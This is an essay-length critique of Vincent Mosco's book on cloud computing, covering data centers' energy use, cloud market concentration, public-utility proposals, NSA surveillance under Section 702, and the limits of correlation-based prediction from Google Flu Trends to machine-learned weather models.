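Data centers' share of the world's electricity use is a poor guide to their effect on one county. An older data center draws 10 to 25 megawatts. A large AI center can draw more than 100 megawatts, using as much electricity in a year as 100,000 households, and the largest one under construction could use as much as 2 million households. The IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030* reports that 140 proposed data centers in Britain could together need 50 gigawatts, 5 more than the country's current peak demand. Developers probably won't build them all. The IEA warns that many projects fall through and that developers often request bigger grid connections than their data centers need at first. Still, a grid company has to plan without knowing which requests are serious.

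Data centers may or may not raise residents' electricity prices. If a region has spare generating capacity, a large, steady customer can lower everyone's bills by sharing the fixed costs. If the region has to build new plants and lines, bills can rise unless regulators make the data centers pay for them. Mosco's complaint about cut-rate power deals has held up better than his forecast. He wrote that operators used their economic power to win these deals, along with tax breaks and relief from pollution rules, and he wanted governments to review the discounts.

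He also worried about water use, particularly in the drought-stricken American West, because many data centers evaporate water to carry heat away. Ecoinsite quotes a Microsoft manager who said the company's newest air-cooled centers, including those in Washington, would need only 1 to 3 percent of the usual amount. That was the company's design target for the servers of 2012. A single rack of AI servers now gives off as much heat as 30 household gas boilers, which is hard to remove with outside air alone. People in a dry town could learn very little from a world total for water use, because the amount depends so much on climate and cooling method.

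Air pollution may become a bigger problem than it was in Quincy. American developers who don't want to wait for a grid connection are planning their own gas-fired power plants, which may run every day, unlike emergency diesel generators. The IEA thinks 15 to 27 gigawatts of these plants could supply data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States. The agency expects greenhouse gas emissions from data centers' electricity to double to about 350 million tonnes by 2035, around 2 percent of the power sector's total.

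### Amazon's lead and the competition inquiries

Building on this scale is expensive. Five technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, and the IEA expected that figure to rise by another 75 percent in 2026. Mosco had argued long before that the industry was too concentrated. In 2016 he wrote that Amazon controlled over a third of the cloud market, and that specialists such as Rackspace kept losing ground to the biggest firms.

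He also accused the leaders of predatory pricing, or selling below cost to drive out competitors. He stated this as a fact to Litwin Books. In *After the Internet* he wrote more cautiously that "some have suggested" Amazon, Google and Microsoft did this and covered their losses with high prices in other businesses. Amazon's accounts don't fit this claim very well. Its first separate results for its cloud business, published in April 2015, showed a quarterly profit of $265 million on sales of about $1.6 billion. Amazon may still have sold particular services at a loss, but its cloud business as a whole did not need a subsidy. Large data centers also cost less to run for the same amount of computing, so low prices alone don't prove predatory pricing.

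Mosco's claims about concentration were better supported. Synergy Research Group, which tracks the industry, estimated that in the third quarter of 2025 Amazon had 29 percent of the world market for cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 20 percent and Google 13 percent. Amazon's share had slipped since 2016 because Microsoft and Google had grown.

In July 2025, after a long investigation, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found that Amazon and Microsoft each received 30 to 40 percent of British spending on cloud infrastructure, and that fewer than 1 percent of customers switched provider in a year. Providers charge fees for moving data out, and software written for one cloud often needs rewriting for another. The authority also found that Microsoft's licensing terms put rivals at a disadvantage when their customers wanted to run Microsoft software. Mosco's charge of predatory pricing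 doesn't cover these problems, which involve customers who can't easily leave. A company that owned its servers also depended on suppliers, but it at least kept its data in its own building. Mosco's answer to the Litwin Books interviewer holds up well on this point.

The investigators recommended that the authority consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status", which would let the authority write rules for each company. The European Union had already passed a Data Act that requires providers to help customers switch and, from January 2027, bans charges for switching. In November 2025 the European Commission also opened investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should come under the Digital Markets Act, its law for the largest platforms. Mosco wanted more radical change than these measures, which all try to make the market work better.

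### The computer as a public utility

Mosco's remedy is to treat the cloud as a public utility, an idea that dates from the 1960s. The computer scientist John McCarthy imagined computing as a public utility in that decade, and the Canadian policy analyst Douglas Parkhill published *The Challenge of the Computer Utility* in 1966. As Mosco reads him, Parkhill thought that information was as essential as water or electricity and needed public control just as much. Mosco told Litwin Books that the cloud was where the electrical industry had been around 1900, when private companies decided who got power. Social movements then won public utilities that, "however unevenly and problematically", supplied everyone at affordable rates.

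Mosco also describes two socialist precedents for the cloud. Soviet researchers proposed a national network of computer centers to help plan the economy, but the leadership never fully funded it. In Chile, Salvador Allende's government began Cybersyn in 1971. It sent production figures by telex from nationalized factories to a computer in Santiago, until the military coup of 1973 ended the project. Fink reads the book as saying that Cybersyn was meant to promote political and economic democracy. Popescu finds both stories fascinating but doubts that they inspired today's cloud the way time-sharing did.

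She seems right about the history. Mosco could answer that he brings them up to show that people once wanted central computing for purposes other than profit, which doesn't require any line of descent. But they are rather poor models for a utility, because both were tools for planners and managers rather than services an ordinary household could sign up for.

By the time of *Becoming Digital* (2017), Mosco thought that the cloud, big data and networked devices together resembled a utility "in all but ownership and control". In a proposal that Fuchs quotes, citizens and their representatives would decide how to use public data, which they could give to schools and health authorities or license to private companies for a fee. Everyone would have equal access to open networks, and the public would control social media platforms. Mosco also wanted governments to break up the technology monopolies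 and regulate commercialism. He leaves it rather unclear how much the state would own. *To the Cloud* mentions both "regulated utilities and public corporations", but capping Amazon's prices would be a much smaller change than taking over its data centers.

Fink found the book's case for regulation "fairly convincing", and it has some merit. Many hospitals, banks and public offices can no longer work without cloud services, and customers who can't leave a provider have little protection against a bad deal.

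There are good arguments against treating cloud companies as public utilities, though. Towns have one water company because laying two sets of pipes down every street would be wasteful. Several cloud companies can build data centers without that kind of waste, and they do compete for new customers. Electricity is much the same whoever sells it, so a regulator can set a price per kilowatt-hour. Cloud companies sell hundreds of services and keep changing them, so a price fixed this year might make no sense next year. If the state owned the data centers instead, taxpayers would have to fund the huge investments that a few companies now make, and would bear the loss if demand for AI disappointed.

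Mosco's fear of state surveillance makes public ownership harder to defend. A government that owned the servers could get at its citizens' data more easily than it can now. He answers that representative institutions should govern the utility, and that it could combine local, national and international control. Privacy would then depend largely on how well those institutions resisted the police and the intelligence agencies, and he gives few details about how they would do it.

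Quincy's electricity already comes from a publicly owned supplier, the Grant County Public Utility District. Public ownership let the district penalize Microsoft for a bad forecast, but it did not stop the company from wasting electricity to avoid the penalty. Rules on switching, licensing and pollution deal with the best-documented problems more directly than public ownership would. They would not bring about the universal access Mosco wanted, but governments could provide some of it without taking over Amazon. He mentions one way, a call in *Nature* for the US government to set up a "Cloud Commons" where biologists could store and analyze genetic data.

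## Surveillance and the claim that data can replace theory

Mosco wanted the public to control the cloud partly because of who can search it now. He complained that central storage gives companies and governments access to people's records, and that enthusiasts for big data think searching those records is enough to understand people. These complaints need separate tests, because a government can spy on people without having any view about whether correlations are enough to understand them.

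### Who can read a file in the cloud

A diary stored only on a laptop is fairly hard for anyone else to read. American police usually need a warrant to search the laptop, and the owner will probably notice if they take it. Once the diary is in the cloud, the provider also has a copy. The police can take their order to the provider, and a court can forbid the provider to tell the customer. In a passage that Sullivan quotes, Mosco contrasts this with the older setting in which "the home computer hard drive is under personal control".

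Encryption protects cloud files less than people tend to assume. Providers generally encrypt the files they store, but most keep the key, so they can decrypt a file when a court orders them to. If only the customer has the key, the provider can hand over only unreadable data, but it also can't search the files for the customer or recover them if the customer loses the key.

Mosco also worried about hackers, but his evidence for this was weaker. In *After the Internet* he cites the 2015 theft of records on 22.1 million US federal employees, contractors, relatives and friends, but the government kept those records on its own systems. A large cloud provider can afford better security staff than a dentist can, so patients may be safer from thieves once their dentist moves their records to the cloud, though more exposed to court orders they never hear about.

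### What the Snowden documents showed

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists a large set of secret documents. One was a court order that required a Verizon subsidiary to hand over daily records of all its customers' calls. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what was said. Other documents described PRISM, a program for obtaining emails, chats and stored files from nine internet companies, including Microsoft, Google, Facebook and Apple.

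An NSA slide described PRISM as collecting "directly from the servers" of these companies. The companies denied this, and later official accounts mostly support them. The government sends a company an identifier, such as a foreigner's email address, and the company has to turn over the messages sent to or from it.

The disclosure most relevant to Mosco's argument came that October, when the Washington Post reported that the NSA and its British counterpart were copying data from the cables between Google's and Yahoo's data centers abroad. Cloud providers constantly copy data between centers so that a fire in one doesn't destroy users' mail, and Google had not yet encrypted all of this traffic. According to one document, the NSA collected more than 181 million records this way in 30 days. In this case the cloud did make an old problem worse, because a firm with a single server in its basement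 would have had no such traffic to tap. Google and Yahoo then encrypted the links.

Mosco's other prominent example is a 2013 contract, worth up to $600 million, for Amazon to build a cloud for the CIA. Sullivan calls it perhaps the most startling case of the government outsourcing its data storage. The contract is weak evidence about surveillance, because Amazon built the cloud on the CIA's premises to hold the agency's own data, and the CIA gained no access to other customers' accounts. Mosco's argument about incentives is better. He says that the leading companies have close ties to the intelligence agencies and cooperate "more often than not" when asked about users. A supplier may well hesitate to fight a big customer in court, but Mosco doesn't show that Amazon cooperated for that reason.

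### What the surveillance achieved

The agencies argue that they need foreigners' messages to catch terrorists and spies, and that much of the world's mail happens to pass through American companies. PRISM operates under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which allows the government to target foreigners outside the United States. A court approves the general procedures but not each target. According to Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026), the government says that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702. That figure shows how often analysts use the material, but not how much they would miss without it.

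The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency with access to classified files, looked into this in 2014 and reached very different conclusions about the two programs. In January it reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the telephone records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. The records had arguably helped identify one unknown suspect, but he was not planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might have found him anyway. Three of the five members wanted the program ended. The two dissenters thought that counting foiled plots was too narrow a test, since investigators could also use the records to reassure themselves that a foreign plot had no American connection.

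In July the board reported that Section 702 had proved valuable. More than a quarter of the NSA's reports on international terrorism used information collected under it. In about 30 cases this information had provided the first lead to unknown terrorists or plots, and in about 20 others it had helped an existing investigation. But the board thought some practices came close to the constitutional limit, including searching the collected messages for Americans' communications.

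The program that gathered everybody's records achieved little, while the one that began with a particular person's address achieved a good deal. This doesn't settle the argument over big data, because analysts also searched the telephone records by starting from a suspicious number. Searching for terrorists by pattern alone would be harder still, because terrorists are so rare. Suppose that 3,000 people in a country of 300 million are plotting attacks, and that a program flags 99 percent of them and 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 2,970 plotters and about 3 million innocent people. Only about one in a thousand of those flagged would be a plotter, and the police would still need some other way to tell which.

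### The law in 2026

Congress ended the bulk collection of telephone records in 2015, but surveillance under Section 702 has grown. The government counted about 89,000 targets in 2013 and now has hundreds of thousands. In 2024 Congress widened the list of businesses that must help with this surveillance, after what The New York Times described as a secret dispute over a data center.

Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026, but surveillance under it continues. The Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026) explains that a court certifies the program for a year at a time, and that each certification remains in force even if the statute expires. The latest certification dates from March 17, 2026. A company that disobeys a valid order faces fines of at least $250,000 a day. Yahoo refused to comply during an earlier gap in the law, in 2008, and lost in court.

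The dispute in Congress over Section 702 is mostly about Americans. Messages from anyone who writes to a targeted foreigner can end up in the database, and, as Michigan Public notes, investigators can search for that person's messages without showing a court probable cause. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, defends Section 702 as the country's "most critical national security tool" and points to more than 50 reforms in 2024. The Office of Rep. Jim Himes (2026) announced an amendment under which the FBI would usually need a court order before seeing the results of searches about Americans.

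The dispute was still unresolved in late November. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that Himes wanted to renew the law before the new Congress arrived, while Senator Ron Wyden opposed renewal without major reforms. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reports that the plan was to put the renewal into the annual defense bill.

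Nobody in this debate proposes that people stop storing their email in the cloud, so some of the harm Mosco feared depends on the rules for searching it. Congress could tighten those rules without changing who owns the servers. Someone would still have to check that the rules are followed, and President Trump removed the oversight board's three Democratic members in January 2025, leaving it without a quorum.

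### Commercial profiling

Mosco thought that companies' use of personal data was the central threat to privacy. Facebook notes which posts a user likes, compares that user with others, and infers what the person may buy. Google does something similar with searches, and Amazon with purchases. In *After the Internet*, Mosco writes that Facebook sells these profiles to marketers, but it usually keeps the profiles and sells the chance to show an advertisement to people who fit a description. He also says that Google profiles people from the content of their Gmail messages. Google announced in 2017 that it would stop doing this for advertising.

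Companies say that users accept profiling in exchange for free services, and would rather see advertisements for things they might want. This defense is reasonable for book recommendations, but less persuasive if insurers continuously monitor customers' health and driving, as Mosco feared they would, because a person who refuses could end up paying more. He regarded privacy as a right of citizenship, "not a tradable commodity", so he would object even if the customer had agreed.

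Profiling also makes people suspicious of coincidences. Mosco's book discusses a medieval text called *The Cloud of Unknowing*, and while Fink was writing his review of the book, his music service played him a piece of the same name. He wondered whether the service had scanned his email or his notes, but could not tell.

Much of this has little to do with renting servers. A hospital pays Amazon to store its files, so Amazon can make a profit without studying the patients. The advertising business is older than the cloud boom, although cheap central storage helped it grow. That business also contributes to state surveillance more directly than the CIA contract did. A US intelligence report declassified in 2023 acknowledged that agencies buy personal data on the open market, which they can do without a warrant.

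### "Correlation is enough"

Companies and agencies collect so much data because they expect to make predictions from it. Chris Anderson, then the editor of *Wired*, made a bold case for this in a 2008 article, "The End of Theory." "With enough data, the numbers speak for themselves," he wrote, and "Correlation is enough." His example was Google, which could translate between languages without using rules of grammar, by comparing many texts that people had already translated. He thought scientists could also make progress without first proposing a model of how things work.

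Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Kenneth Cukier are more careful in *Big Data* (2013), the book Mosco mainly attacks. They say big data is about "what, not why", and that knowing what will happen is often enough to act on. One of their examples comes from New York, where underground cables sometimes catch fire and blow off manhole covers. Researchers used old repair records to rank the manholes by risk, and the top tenth of the list included 44 percent of the manholes that later had serious incidents. The electricity company could send its inspectors there first, even without knowing the exact cause of each fire.

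Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier discuss Anderson's article but do not accept its conclusion. They reply that "Big data itself is founded on theory", since analysts need statistics and some idea of which data to collect and how to interpret the results. They expect the search for causes to continue but no longer come first in many fields. They also warn against punishing people for what a computer predicts they will do. Their position is much closer to Mosco's than his use of the book suggests.

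### Mosco's objections to digital positivism

Mosco attacks digital positivism, the belief that data and correlation are enough, but he grants that big data works for simple questions, such as what people of a given age and income like. He had himself used a pioneering program that analyzed the content of texts as a graduate student in the early 1970s.

Mosco objects first that the numbers lose their context. One person may "like" a post about a funeral out of sympathy and another out of malice, but Facebook records the same click. Big data also neglects history, because predictions based on past behavior depend on people continuing to behave the same way. And someone has to decide what to count. The New Inquiry's *View From Nowhere* makes a similar complaint about *Dataclysm*, a book by the president of the dating site OkCupid. The book's subtitle promises to show who we are when we think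 no one is watching, which suggests that data gathered without people's knowledge is free of anyone's point of view.

Mosco's last objection is the familiar one that correlation is not explanation, and its force depends on what the analyst wants to do. If a shopkeeper notices that sales of school uniforms and pencil cases rise together every August, big data's defenders are right that this correlation is enough to justify ordering more pencil cases. But Mosco's objection applies if the shopkeeper halves the price of uniforms in March to sell more pencil cases, which will fail because the start of term causes both rises.

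The label "positivism" is a little unfair. A blog post, *Positivism and Big Data* (2014), argues that critics misrepresent positivism, whose core is the view that all knowledge comes from experience. Many positivists cared a great deal about scientific theory and would have found Anderson's article odd. However, Mosco's objections don't depend on the label.

### Google Flu Trends

Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier open their book with Google Flu Trends, which Mosco counts among the failures of big data. Google launched it in 2008 to estimate how many Americans were seeing a doctor with flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) already published this figure, but about two weeks late. Google's engineers compared 50 million common search terms with the CDC's past figures and kept the 45 that fitted best.

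In *The Parable of Google Flu*, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) explain what went wrong. The engineers had 50 million search terms to match against only 1,152 data points. If a term unrelated to flu had a one-in-a-million chance of fitting that data closely, about 50 such terms would fit by chance, more than Google kept. The engineers did have to throw out terms about high school basketball, which is played during flu season. Partly for this reason, Lazer and colleagues call the first version "part flu detector, part winter detector". It missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which began in spring.

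Google revised the model, but its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. In early 2013 the model estimated more than twice as many doctor visits as the CDC. Lazer and his colleagues suspect that Google's search engine caused part of the error. It had begun to suggest related searches and possible diagnoses, so people who merely had a cough could end up searching for flu. The model treated the extra searches as extra illness, an example of what Mosco means by missing context.

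Google Flu Trends had a mean absolute error of 0.486, while a simple projection from the CDC's old figures and the time of year had an error of 0.311. Google would therefore have done better by ignoring its searches. But the searches did contain useful information about flu, because a model that combined the two sources had an error of 0.232, a quarter less than the projection alone. Google's mistake was to rely only on the searches and let the model become outdated, so its failure counts against Anderson much more than against Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier. Google closed the service on August 20, 2015, according to *Algorithmic futures*.

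### Forecasting the weather without the equations

Weather forecasting is a harder case for Mosco. Since the 1950s, forecasters have used computers to solve the equations of physics for air, heat and moisture. A newer kind of model is trained without those equations, on about 40 years of past weather, to predict the atmosphere six hours ahead. It repeats that step to forecast ten days or more. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put such a model into daily use in February 2025. The center said the new model beat its physics-based model on many measures, by up to 20 percent, and used about a thousandth of the energy to make a forecast.

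Anderson could fairly claim this as a success. Mosco's defenders could answer that theory helped produce the data, even though it didn't make the forecast. Nobody measured the temperature over every patch of ocean for 40 years, so the center had filled the gaps with a physics-based model, and the new model learned from the result. The new model also needs the older physics-based system to work out today's weather before it can predict tomorrow's.

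The new models are weakest at forecasting events with few or no precedents in their training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed the strongest tropical cyclones, categories 3 to 5, from a model's training data and then tested it on category 5 storms. It predicted weaker ones. When they removed strong storms from only one ocean, the model did better there, apparently because it had learned from storms elsewhere. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025) likewise found that the physics-based model was still better at forecasting record-breaking heat, cold and wind, the conditions in which people most need a forecast.

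Planetary orbits allow a cleaner test because the law the model is supposed to find is already known. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a model on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems until it predicted their positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. The formula that best fit its answers looked nothing like Newton's law of gravity, and it changed from one group of solar systems to another. The model had apparently learned rules of thumb that worked for little besides predicting orbits.

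Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) got a better result in *From Kepler to Newton* by training a similar model, with some noise, to predict positions as continuous quantities. The model learned to fit ellipses, as Johannes Kepler had in the seventeenth century. When they also limited its input to the most recent positions, it formed an internal representation of Newton's forces. So a model can get from data to something like a law, but the researchers had to build in a modest piece of theory, the idea that a planet's next move depends on its present state and not on its whole history.

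Accurate prediction is therefore real knowledge, and Mosco gives it too little credit, but it isn't the same as explanation. Kepler's ellipses were enough to predict where Mars would be a year later. Newton's law of gravitation also explained the tides, and engineers can use it to put a satellite into an orbit that nothing has followed before.

### Clouds in literature

Mosco ends the book with clouds from earlier works, which he offers as reminders of other ways of knowing. In Aristophanes' comedy *The Clouds*, first performed in 423 BC, a man in debt enrolls at Socrates' school to learn how to argue his way out of paying. The school worships the clouds and teaches cleverness with little concern for truth. *The Cloud of Unknowing*, by an anonymous fourteenth-century English monk, advises readers that they cannot reach God by thinking and must rely on love. Fink takes Mosco to be asking whether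 vast amounts of information will ever lead to wisdom. David Mitchell's *Cloud Atlas* (2004) tells six stories set centuries apart, in which souls seem to drift from one age to another like clouds. Readers have to work out how the stories are connected, and a list of shared details wouldn't be enough.

Buchanan found this part of the book fascinating and thought it helped explain the metaphor's power, but Sullivan's complaint that the link to computing is forced seems fairer. He adds that the readings come so late that they feel like "an afterthought". *The Clouds* would fit better in the chapter on advertising, since it satirizes people who sell persuasion. The monk was writing about God, and his argument is not an objection to predicting flu by counting sick people. Mosco could say that he only wanted to show that knowledge has purposes other than prediction, but a doctor listening to a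 patient or a historian reading old letters would have been a clearer example.

Popescu could not see how the literary readings related to the critique before them either. Her more serious complaint was that Mosco's account of digital positivism needed to go beyond Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier's much-criticized book. Mosco says that digital positivism is becoming dominant, but his main example is a book whose authors reject that position's boldest claim. To show that the belief was spreading, he needed to cite researchers who had given up on theory and some evidence of what their work lost as a result.
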